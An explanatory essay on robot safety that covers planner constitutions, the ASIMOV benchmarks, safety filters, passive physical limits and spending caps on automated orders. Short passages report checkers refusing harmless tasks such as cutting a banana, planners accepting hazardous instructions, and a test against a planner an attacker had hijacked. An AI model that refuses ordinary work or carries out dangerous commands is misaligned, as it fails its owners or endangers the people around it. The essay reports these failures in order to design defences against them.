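The last constitution had the best average, 84.3%, but in normal mode it beat the model with no constitution by only about four points. Even this overstates its advantage, because the researchers asked the model without rules a vaguer question. The short appeal to a good person did slightly better. Long, specific rules made the biggest difference in adversary mode, probably because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves little to the model's judgment. Amendment improved some constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse. A text of almost 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, is also slow for a robot to apply and hard for people to review.

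None of these percentages measures severe harm directly. The generated constitutions include rules about politeness, recycling and caring for plants, and people judged whether instructions were undesirable, a much broader category than instructions that could kill. A robot that got every question about manners wrong could be safer than one that missed a single question about hot oil. Sermanet and colleagues present their constitutions as research, not as something to install where people need a safety guarantee.

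Another test used the rules as a second check on a planner that an attacker had already taken over. A second model reviewed seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, such as driving into a pedestrian. It caught five without a constitution or any special prompting, and all seven with some of the amended constitutions. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that blocked every command would also have had a perfect score.

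### Whether models notice danger

Later models contain much more information about danger than they can reliably apply. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. In one of its text scenarios, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the danger.

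GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, which a planner needs to do. The top scores were 74% for whether an action would raise or lower the risk, and 66% for how severe the most likely injury would be after the action. Smaller models, which a robot could run without an internet connection, generally scored lower still.

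Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. At top speed, the home robot covers 75 cm in 0.75 seconds. If the estimate is too early, the robot pauses needlessly, but if it is too late, the robot can no longer prevent the injury.

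The models did worst on rules about a particular robot's physical limits. A typical test gives the model a rule, such as that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and asks it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More computing time for reasoning helped, especially for the smaller models. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 further examples, teaching it to list each object and check it against the rule before answering. It broke the rules less often than any other model, with reasoning half as long as before. This is encouraging for makers who know their robot's limits and can train a model on them, although the tests used still pictures rather than a moving arm.

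A model can recognise a danger and still not refuse to cause it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, robot planners rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost no hazardous instructions. Many of these planners are two generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. It is still worth testing whether models act on the hazards they recognise, because a benchmark made only of questions can't measure this.

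Google DeepMind's newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, does look at behaviour. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe requests to the software that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The company released the test in July 2026 with a new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear, and that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

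The company ran these tests on its own product, and a better score than a rival's may still be too low for a kitchen. The same announcement gives an average error of 0.96 seconds for finding the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. With hot oil instead of coffee, an error that size would cause a serious spill. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying whole robots, says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model under test conditions and does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The home robot's maker would have to repeat the tests with its own arm and cameras in a customer's untidy kitchen.

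### Refusing too much

A checker can also fail by blocking harmless actions. In a live trial by Sermanet and colleagues, a model using a webcam correctly approved cutting a banana with a knife and rejected using the knife on a hand, with a "violation score" of 92%. Another time, it rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also once rejected cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers did not count this as an error because people disagree about it.

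False refusals matter more than they seem to, because nearly everything a home robot does is harmless. Suppose its planner proposes 1,000 steps a day, one of them dangerous, and the checker misjudges 12.3% of both harmless and dangerous steps. That error rate would match the 87.7% that the longest constitution scored in normal mode. The checker would block about 123 harmless steps a day and let a dangerous one through roughly every eight days. Most owners would look for a way to turn the checker off within a few days.

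Plain accuracy combines the two kinds of error. Of the 287 videos in ASIMOV-2.0, 193 show no realistic injury, so a model that always answered "no danger" would be right about 67% of them but useless as a safeguard. The picture test has the opposite flaw. It counts only the forbidden objects that a model points to, so a model that pointed to nothing would have a perfect record. Jindal and colleagues did check separately that their extra training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed.

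Makers should therefore report two rates for the same checker at the same setting, the share of dangerous actions it allowed and the share of harmless actions it blocked. They can trade one against the other by changing the violation score at which the robot refuses. Refusing at 20% instead of 50% will catch more dangerous actions but also block more harmless ones, such as cutting a banana. For scores between a low threshold and a high one, the robot could pause and ask its owner, who would tolerate this twice a day but not fifty times. The trade-off also appears in IS-Bench, a simulated-home test in the *Taxonomy* review, where prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish their tasks.

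### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a checker gets through 300 independent tests without missing a danger. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A checker with a 1% failure rate would get a perfect score with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

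A single miss in 300 tests weakens the conclusion, because the miss rate could then be as high as about 1.6%. It would take roughly 470 tests with only one miss to bring that limit back down to 1%. Even if the checker catches all seven commands to the self-driving car, it could still be missing up to 35% of such commands.

Only dangerous cases count towards the rate of missed dangers. ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 text scenarios, but the proposed action makes an injury more likely in only 41 of them. A model that judged all 41 correctly could still miss up to 7% of such actions in general. For the 94 videos with a realistic injury, the corresponding limit is about 3%.

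Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the danger comes up. The home robot fries food about 100 times a year. If the toddler gets in its way a tenth of those times, a checker that misses 1% of such dangers will miss one every ten years in each home, or 1,000 a year across 10,000 robots. Other safeguards and luck would prevent many of the burns. But showing by testing alone that the checker misses no more than one danger in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

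Those tests would also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred photographs of the same pan are closer to one test than to 300, because a model that misses clear oil in one will probably miss it in the others. ASIMOV-2.0 is more varied, but Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed, and a real kitchen has plenty of such cases. If a maker corrects the checker after each failure and reruns the same tests, a perfect score mostly shows that the corrections worked on those tests.

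Google DeepMind doesn't rely on a model's judgment alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about safety as one layer, which can trigger separate low-level systems such as collision avoidance. The terms in the newer planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid using the planner for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. A robot that carries hot oil past a toddler arguably falls under that ban, so its maker would need something other than the model to prevent a burn.

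## Enforcing physical limits outside the planner

A planner can break a rule that it has interpreted correctly. Many planners score each action by adding points for progress on the task and subtracting points for danger, so a large enough gain can outweigh a danger. Suppose a short route through the kitchen earns the home robot 10 points more than a long one, hitting someone carries a penalty of 500 points, and the planner estimates a 1% chance of a collision on the short route. The expected penalty is only 5 points, so the planner picks the short route. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to training robots with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Such training usually makes safety one objective among several, not a hard constraint, and the robot may still move dangerously in situations unlike those in its training. A planner that follows a written constitution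 can also misinterpret the rule or the scene.

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action against physical limits after the planner has chosen it. The check ignores task progress, so no amount of it can outweigh a limit.

### Pass, alter or replace

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a filter's two aims. It must keep the machine within its limits, and as long as it does that, it should change the planner's commands as little as possible. In the home robot, the loop could run like this, perhaps 20 times a second:

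1. The planner proposes an action, such as driving towards the table at 0.9 m/s.
2. The filter takes the latest positions and speeds from the sensors and predicts where the action would lead.
3. If the robot would stay within its limits and could still keep to them afterwards, the filter passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter alters the command, for example by lowering the speed, or replaces it with a fallback such as braking.

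The prediction is necessary because a machine can be within a limit now and unable to avoid exceeding it a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

One kind of safety filter approves an action only if a fallback would still work afterward. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare several filters of this kind. Model predictive shielding simulates one short step of the planner's action followed by the fallback. If the whole simulated path is safe and ends somewhere the robot can safely remain, the filter allows the step. Otherwise it starts the fallback it checked in the previous round. Another method, gatekeeper, tries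 different times for switching to the fallback and follows the planner for as long as it safely can.

These filters can be too cautious because they judge an action by the fallback rather than by what the planner would have done next. For example, a plan to drive towards a wall and turn left just before it may be safe, but a filter whose only fallback is to brake in a straight line will block the approach once the robot could no longer stop in time. Kim and colleagues show that gatekeeper lets the planner act in every situation where model predictive shielding does, and in some where model predictive shielding would override it.

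Filters already protect people in aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. The planner in this case was the pilot, but a practical advantage of filters is that they work the same way whether the commands come from a person, a simple program or a neural network.

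A maker can therefore test the filter thoroughly without analysing the planner, and needn't repeat that work each time it installs a new language model. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in a system, but that the maker should still have some confidence in the planner. A home robot whose filter intervened every few seconds would be exhausting to live with, and would rely entirely on the filter for safety.

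### How fast the robot may approach

Many filters use a control barrier function to work out how much to alter a command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the home robot, *h* can be the distance *d* to the nearest person minus a minimum distance of 0.3 m:

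*h* = *d* − 0.3

The filter then requires *h* to shrink no faster than α*h* (d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*), where α is a positive number that the designer sets. The maximum rate at which the robot may approach the limit therefore falls as it gets closer.

Let α be 1 per second. If the robot is 1.0 m from someone standing still, *h* is 0.7 m and the robot may approach at up to 0.7 m/s. At 0.5 m it may approach at 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 m it may not approach at all. If it always moves at the fastest permitted speed, *h* falls from 0.7 m to about 0.26 m after one second and 0.03 m after three, but in theory never reaches zero. If a sensor error leaves the robot only 0.2 m away, *h* is −0.1 m, and the same formula makes the robot back off at 0.1 m/s or more.

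A higher α lets the robot stay fast for longer but requires harder braking. With α at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 0.4 m/s from half a metre away, twice the speed allowed with α at 1 per second. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α times its speed, so at 1 m/s it must brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The lower setting is better when the robot is carrying a pan of oil, because the braking is gentler.

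The filter selects the permitted command closest to the planner's. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from a person and the planner proposes moving at 0.6 m/s towards them and 0.6 m/s to the side. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot moves past the person instead of stopping. This calculation is small enough to repeat many times a second.

It assumes that the filter can set the robot's speed directly, but motors supply force, and a heavy robot takes time to change speed. Ames and colleagues describe a version for this case that limits how *h* accelerates as well as how fast it shrinks.

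### When no safe action exists

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, starting from 1.0 m away, the robot has to retreat at 0.9 m/s to keep the gap from shrinking faster than the allowed 0.7 m/s. But it can't reach that speed instantly from a standstill, and there may be a wall behind it.

Even a robot that could instantly reverse at its top speed of 1 m/s would soon fail to keep the minimum distance. After about 0.15 seconds the gap would be down to 0.9 m, where the formula requires the robot to retreat at that top speed. From then on the person would close the gap at 0.6 m/s and come within the minimum distance one second later. Starting further away would only delay this, because the person is faster than the robot.

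The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only if, in every situation that could arise, the robot has some available action that satisfies the formula. Specifying a distance limit doesn't ensure that such an action exists. Ames and colleagues describe how to build a better *h* by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and calculating the smallest distance the robot would reach during it. This accounts for weak brakes and slow motors, but no manoeuvre lets a slow robot escape a faster person indefinitely.

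Limits can also contradict each other. If a toddler is standing half a metre behind the robot, the robot may reverse at only 0.2 m/s, but the person in front may require it to reverse at 0.9 m/s, and no speed satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts and gives ways to check in advance where all the limits can be met, for machines whose motion follows linear equations. A kitchen with people walking about doesn't fit such equations, so the maker also has to decide what the robot does when the limits can't all be met.

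A maker might reasonably promise only that the robot won't close the gap itself, and that it will be standing still or backing away if someone walks into it. The collision is then much like walking into a table, provided the robot isn't holding a knife or hot oil. If it is, it needs a much larger minimum distance and probably shouldn't cross a busy room at all.

The filter can also stop the robot from finishing harmless work. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which a filtered machine settles at an unwanted resting point or moves in an endless cycle. For example, if the owner stands between the robot and the table, the robot may creep to within 0.3 m of the owner and wait there indefinitely. This is a nuisance but not severe, and the planner can usually solve it by choosing another route or asking the owner to move.

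### The consequence engine

A filter can also compare many possible actions by simulating them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes such a system, called a consequence engine, and tests it on small wheeled robots. The arena was 220 cm by 180 cm and contained a "hole", a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A second robot stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

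Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible movements of the first robot and their effects on the second, looking ten seconds ahead. It rated the danger to each robot from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The researchers explain the principle with the example of a robot that has four possible actions when a person is about to walk into a nearby hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
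|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. If some are safer than others, it chooses the one least dangerous for the human, which here is a deliberate collision. This goes further than the design duty, which doesn't require rescue.

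In the first trial, the robot was alone and avoided the hole every time. In every run of the second, it intercepted a robot playing the human by getting close enough to trigger that robot's obstacle avoidance. The researchers don't give the number of runs for these two trials. In the third, two robots playing humans headed for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the first robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

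Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, points out that the robot had enough time to save at least one of the other two. It failed because it dithered, starting towards one and then turning towards the other, and lost too much time to reach either. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, traces this to the engine's half-second cycle, since each new round of simulations could reverse the previous choice. The successful runs depended partly on luck, when small differences in starting position or timing made one robot's danger show up first.

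Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. Their reason is fair for deciding whom to save, but almost any fixed choice would have been better than saving neither. A home robot could face the same problem with a danger it creates itself, if its pan starts to tip with the owner on one side and a toddler on the other. The filter should therefore stick to an evasive movement once it has started one, unless another becomes safer by a clear margin.

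Winfield, writing for Robohub, compares the engine to a governor that rules out some of the robot's actions. But the engine described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) was less strict. It scored each action by a weighted sum of progress towards the goal and danger, then chose the action with the highest score. The researchers gave danger more weight, but progress can still outweigh danger in such a sum if the weights are wrong.

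The experimental setup also made the engine's task easier. The engine ran on a laptop, used an external tracking system to locate the robots, and had the hole's position programmed in. It assumed that the other robot would keep going in a straight line. That was nearly true in the arena but would be a poor assumption about a toddler. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four later experiments with humanoid robots, again with a robot in place of the human, and reports that a separate "ethical layer" enabled the robot to prevent harm.

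### Filters that recognise what is in the scene

A barrier function must be given the obstacles a robot should avoid. These can't include every object, or the robot could never pick up a pan. Recent filters use a vision-language model to distinguish the robot's target from the obstacles, then use a barrier function to limit the robot's motion.

Hu and colleagues built a filter of this type called AEGIS for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model identifies the one object in the scene most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Other software finds that object in the image, measures it with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper. A barrier function then keeps the two ellipsoids apart by correcting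 the arm's commands 20 times a second.

Hu and colleagues tested the AEGIS filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects as obstacles. When the arm could both shift and rotate its gripper, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the arm could only shift the gripper, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. With both kinds of motion, the robot also completed 67.5% of its tasks instead of 57.8%, because it knocked over fewer objects and buried its target less often. It did worse on the longest tasks, however. The researchers found that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, after which the model sometimes behaved erratically.

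AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the filter has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31.1% of the full-motion episodes, usually because the software picked the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or underestimated its size. Other collisions involved the rest of the arm, which AEGIS doesn't protect. *VLPSA* (2026) aims to extend this kind of protection to the robot's full body.

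AEGIS also looks for obstacles only once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models are too slow to consult at every step, so a filter built on them becomes out of date as soon as something moves. Their filter, KNOWS, instead uses the model that already controls the arm. That model has components called attention heads, which give more weight to some parts of the image than others, and the researchers found one that reliably picks out the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS treats everything else it tracks as an obstacle and updates the positions at every step. If the signal from the attention head is unclear, KNOWS treats the target as an obstacle too, and if no safe movement exists, it makes an emergency stop.

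Park and colleagues compared it with a filter that started with perfect information about the obstacles but never updated that information. These are the shares of simulated episodes with a collision, averaged over their four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
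| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

With moving obstacles, the filter that never updated was hardly better than no filter. This result matters more for a home than the results with still objects, because people in a kitchen move. The moving obstacles were easier to avoid than people, since they travelled in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm, and then stopped. Even so, KNOWS had a collision in more than a quarter of those episodes.

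KNOWS is also not fully independent, because it gets the target from the same model it is supposed to check. If that model mistook a child's hand for a cup and the tracker had detected the hand, the filter would exempt the hand from its list of obstacles. The researchers trained the tracker to outline movable objects, so it might not detect the hand at all. A home robot would need a separate detector for people, and the planner should not be able to remove anyone from the obstacle list.

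Other researchers are working on filters that accept new limits in words. *From Words to Safety* (2025) applies this to mobile robots, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) applies it to robot arms. The second paper examines whether one filter can enforce many spoken or written limits, including ones that weren't in its training, and compares it with filters built for a single limit. If this works, an owner could tell the robot to keep hot things away from the baby without waiting for the maker to write a new filter.

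A simpler arrangement may suit a maker today, in which the language model recognises what the robot is carrying and the filter sets the minimum distance to match, say 0.3 m for a towel and 1.5 m for hot oil. The filter should start from the larger distance and reduce it only when the model is confident that the load is harmless. If the model fails to recognise the oil, the robot is needlessly slow around people instead of dangerously fast. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the model could still mistake oil for water.

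### What the filter can't represent

A filter protects people only from dangers that its sensors detect and its model includes. The model behind *h* includes only distance and speed, so the filter would let the robot mop the top stair and leave it slippery with soap, as long as the robot stayed 0.3 m from everyone. The filter also can't keep the robot away from a toddler hidden from its sensors behind a cupboard door. It can even cause an injury by braking so hard that hot oil spills from the pan.

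Delay is a more ordinary problem. If the position data are 0.2 seconds old, a person walking at 1.6 m/s may be 0.32 m closer than the filter calculates, which uses up the whole minimum distance. The designer can add this possible error to the minimum, raising it to 0.62 m. From a metre away, the robot could then approach at only 0.38 m/s instead of 0.7 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version of this remedy, in which the filter's model includes a range of possible errors instead of assuming that the machine will behave exactly as predicted. They warn that a guarantee is invalid when reality differs significantly from the model. This can still happen if the designer guesses too narrow a range.

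One response is to use several layers that don't fail together. The planner checks its constitution, the filter limits the approach speed, and a simple proximity sensor or bumper activates at short range. The sensor should have its own wiring and work without the camera. Winfield and colleagues' robots had a similar arrangement. They avoided nearby obstacles with their own infrared sensors, while the consequence engine relied on the external tracking system.

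### Limits that need no sensors

The last layer should be the robot's body. A passive limit is a physical property that reduces harm without any sensing or computing, so it still works when the software has crashed. Winfield uses the blunt plastic airline knife to illustrate what the philosopher James Moor called an implicit ethical agent. The knife can't recognise a person, but it is hard to hurt anyone badly with it.

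Low mass is the most general passive limit. A 20 kg version of the home robot would have 10 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, compared with 30 joules for the 60 kg version, and would do less damage if it fell on someone. But a light robot tips over more easily when it lifts a heavy pot, so a low centre of mass matters even more.

The maker can also limit force by choosing weak motors or fitting a clutch that slips when the arm meets too much resistance. An arm that can push or lift with no more than 50 newtons can't crush someone's chest, whatever the planner commands. It also can't lift more than about 5 kg, which is enough for a frying pan but not for a full stockpot. A limit in software is easier to adjust, but a fault could disable it.

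Soft covers spread the impact in space and time. The average force of a collision is roughly the energy divided by the distance over which the robot stops. If a hard shell and the person's body together give way by 1 cm, a 30-joule collision produces an average force of 3,000 newtons. If a padded cover lets the robot stop over 5 cm, the average falls to 600 newtons, which is still a hard blow. At 0.3 m/s, a speed the filter would permit at 0.6 m from a person, the energy is only 2.7 joules and the average force with padding is 54 newtons. The maker would still have to measure the peak force and compare it with the contact limits for each part of the body.

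The filter slows the robot before most collisions, and the padding softens those the filter doesn't prevent. Both leave the robot less useful than an unrestricted one. A maker who wants a robot that can lift an adult out of a bath can't rely on weak motors for safety, and would need better sensors, a stricter filter and much more testing.

Padding on the robot also doesn't protect people from a sharp knife or hot oil in its gripper. The passive limit for these hazards has to be in the tool. The robot could chop vegetables in a closed food processor that won't run with the lid off, and fry in a deep, covered pan that it can't lift from the hob until the oil has cooled.

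## Capping the money a robot can commit

Weak motors and thick padding limit the physical harm a home robot can do, but the robot can still order 400 chickens. A spending cap that operates outside the planner limits how much the robot can commit its owner to pay.

### How a robot's order binds its owner

To set up grocery shopping, the owner opens an account with a shop, saves her card there and gives the robot the login. From then on, the robot's planner can fill a basket and send the order. The shop's software checks that the login and card are valid, and the card issuer pays. Nobody at the shop knows whether the owner or the robot placed the order, and it can go through without anyone at the shop or in the owner's home reading it.

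US law can still treat this as a binding contract. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter prevents courts from denying a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law, mostly state law, determines who that person is. According to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, states have widely adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act with minor variations, while New York has its own statute. The uniform act treats an electronic agent as a tool, so its actions count as those of the person using it. If a company programs a computer to reorder goods when stocks run low, the orders bind the company even if no employee sees them, and someone who uses a robot to reorder eggs is in much the same position.

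UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, offers countries a model law with similar rules. Under this law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated orders. If they haven't, the law attributes an order to the person who used the system to place it, even if the result was unexpected.

### Which mistakes the owner can undo

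Suppose the owner herself types 400 instead of 4 on the shop's website. Under the uniform act, she can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. But this rule covers only errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her own robot picks the wrong number, she must rely on the general law of mistake, which is less certain to help her.

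Another part of the act could help a robot's owner. Under Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, if two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a mistaken order that the procedure would have revealed. A robot's maker could therefore ask shops to agree to query any order more than ten times a household's usual quantity. A shop that skipped this check might then have to take back goods ordered by mistake.

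Under an optional article in UNCITRAL's model law, the shop can't rely on the robot's order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Relevant circumstances include the type of transaction and the usual practice between the parties. An order for 400 chickens from a household that normally buys one a week might qualify. Forty separate orders of €80 probably wouldn't, because each looks normal to the shop. The article applies only in countries that enact it, and only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise.

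The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo an automated mistake without such an article. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a program that placed most of the exchange's standing buy and sell orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from a program belonging to another trader, B2C2. The program had too few orders to work from, so it had used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate.

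In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority of the court held that Quoine had broken its contract, which described completed orders as irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the majority examined what its programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he had known that only someone acting by mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They accepted that he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

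This reasoning would probably not help the robot's owner. The shop's programmer wrote software that sells chickens at €8 each, and presumably didn't design it to trap faulty robots. The majority also relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Their test would be hard to apply to a seller that uses a language model to negotiate, since no programmer chose its answer.

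One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because any human trader who saw them would have recognised a fundamental mistake. B2C2 did recognise one the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's approach seems fairer to someone whose software has failed, but the owner would still have a weaker case than Quoine's, because the chickens were at their normal price and some customers do want 400.

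The majority pointed out that the parties had chosen not to bargain for a right to review or cancel trades. Businesses can write such a right into their contracts, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting model terms for contracts between businesses. Consumers can rarely negotiate with a shop. In the EU they can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not if the goods spoil quickly, as fresh chicken does. Blocking an order before it becomes a contract is much safer than relying on a right to cancel it afterward.

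### What to count before the order goes out

A payment filter can check a robot's orders the way the safety filter checks its movements. It is a separate program, ideally run by the owner's bank or a payment company, that receives every order from the planner and passes it to the shop only if it is within the owner's limits. The planner can't change those limits. The owner sets them through her phone or bank rather than by talking to the robot, which could mishear her.

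The simplest control is a limit on each purchase. A limit of €200 blocks an order for 400 chickens but allows one for 25. It also allows the robot to order 25 chickens forty times, for a total of €8,000. An ordinary fault could easily cause this. If the shop's receipts don't reach the robot, the planner may treat each order as failed and place it again.

A cumulative limit of €400 in any 30 days would stop the robot after two of those orders. The 30 days should be a moving window, because a limit per calendar month would allow €400 on 31 March and another €400 on 1 April. The filter also has to count each order at the time of approval. If it waited until the shop charged the card, the robot could place all forty orders before the first charge appeared.

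Both limits fail if the filter counts only the first payment. A subscription at €49 a month for 24 months looks like a €49 purchase but commits the owner to €1,176. Eight such subscriptions would cost €392 in the first month, just inside the cumulative limit, and €9,408 in total. The filter has to add up everything the owner will owe. If a subscription renews automatically, the filter counts all payments up to the earliest date she can end it. If the order data don't include a length or a maximum, the filter should treat the amount as unlimited and refuse the order.

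The table shows what happens when the robot tries each commitment separately, starting with nothing spent.

| The robot tries to make | €200 limit per purchase | Plus €400 limit in 30 days | Plus count of the whole obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for 400 chickens | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forty orders of €200 | Owner owes €8,000 | Owner owes €400 | Owner owes €400 |
| A subscription at €49 for 24 months | Owner owes €1,176 | Owner owes €1,176 | Blocked |
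| An unlimited guarantee of a loan | No maximum | No maximum | Blocked |

Within these limits, the filter can require the owner to confirm anything above a threshold, such as €100. It should generate the confirmation request from the order data, not from the planner's description. If the planner has misread 2 as 20, its description may still be "chicken for the week", whereas the filter's request would show 20 chickens for €160 and the cancellation deadline. If the owner doesn't answer, the order should lapse.

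The filter can delay payments that the owner can't reverse, such as bank transfers and gift cards. The delay should last until she has had a few waking hours to notice the payment, so the filter would hold a transfer proposed at 3 a.m. until about noon. Small sums should be exempt, because delaying every purchase would make the robot useless for buying breakfast.

The last control is to give the filter a token instead of the owner's card number. A token is a substitute number that works only for certain shops, amounts and dates, and the owner can cancel it without replacing her card. Cancelling it stops payments, but she still owes what the robot has already agreed to. If she cancels after three months of the subscription, the other 21 payments, or €1,029, may still be due. A token also doesn't help at a shop that delivers first and bills later, because the robot can create a debt there without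 paying. So the robot shouldn't hold shop logins, and every order should go through the filter.

Companies have started to build parts of this system. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the owner signs a digital "mandate" stating what a software agent may buy. For purchases made while she is away, the mandate can include a price limit and an expiry date. In the same month OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a protocol that gives a shop a token valid only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. A signed mandate also helps in a dispute by showing what the owner authorised. It doesn't by itself establish the total cost of a two-year contract, so the maker still needs to ensure that the whole obligation is counted.

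### What Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes

Financial firms had to learn to cap automated spending before anyone sold a robot that could buy groceries. Knight Capital, a US broker, sent customers' orders to stock exchanges through a program called a router, which still contained an old function that the firm no longer meant to use. According to Advisor.ca, Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly in late July 2012. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent over four million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares.

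Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The fault resembles that of the robot that never receives its receipts. Each order could look reasonable, and the problem was visible only in the total.

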